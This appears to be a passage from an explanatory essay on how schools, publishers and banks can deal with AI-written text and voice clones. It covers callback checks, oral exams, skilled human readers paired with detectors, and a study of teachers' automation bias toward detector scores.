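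Another approach is to punish faults that anyone can verify. ICLR requires people to disclose their use of AI, and it forbids false claims and invented data whether or not AI produced them. An editor who finds that a reference doesn't exist can act without proving whether a person or AI wrote the sentence.

For callers, the equivalent check is to hang up and call back on a number already on file. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't help a fraudster pass, because the check tests who answers that phone. It can still fail if a fraudster has recently changed the number on file, or if staff make exceptions for callers who sound genuine. If a bank calls back only when a voice seems odd, it is again relying on the clerk to notice a fake.

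Schools can use supervised exams, which Scarfe and colleagues call a simple remedy, but these don't cover coursework. A short oral exam can test whether a student understands an essay, and the grade can rest on what the student knows. It can't prove who wrote the essay, since a student may understand one that a chatbot wrote, and a nervous student may explain their own work badly. Oral exams also take a lot of time, since examining 1,000 students for ten minutes each takes 167 hours.

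### Should trained people stay in the process?

A skilled reader can reduce the time needed by choosing whom to question. In the example of 1,000 essays, frequent AI users would pick out about 84 students, including 46 of the 50 who used AI. Questioning them would take 14 hours. The weaker readers would pick out about 519 students and find 28 of the 50, while choosing the same number at random would find 26. The 38 honest students whom the skilled readers suspect would lose only ten minutes each, provided that the conversation carries no penalty or stigma. A few randomly chosen students should face the same questions, so that being invited doesn't amount to being accused.

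People can also explain why they suspect a text is AI-written. A detector's score of 87% gives a student no specific claim to answer, but others can check a reader's claim that a reference is invented or that the text contradicts itself. Reasons based on style deserve much less weight, because vocabulary, the clue the experts used most, also led them to accuse human writers.

A human reader is also a useful second opinion when the software is wrong. On the articles that Russell and colleagues disguised, the detector GPTZero caught only 47%, while the experts' vote caught them all. Suppose a school acts only when both a detector and a skilled reader flag an essay, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and the reader 4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 0.04% of human essays. If 5% of all essays were AI-written, about 99% of accusations would then be correct.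 But formulaic human writing may trigger false alarms from both. If the reader also wrongly flagged half of the essays that the detector did, only about 90% of accusations would be correct.

A teacher's judgement is independent of an AI detector only if the teacher makes it before seeing the detector's score. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with an invented detection report. Teachers shown an AI score of 87% thought AI authorship more likely than those shown 7%, and they gave the paper lower marks, including for originality and logical structure. The study used only one paper, in Chinese, and few of the teachers had used detectors before, so experienced users might react less. Still, a university that shows teachers the score before asking for their judgement may count a detector's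 mistake twice, once in the score and again in the teacher's opinion.
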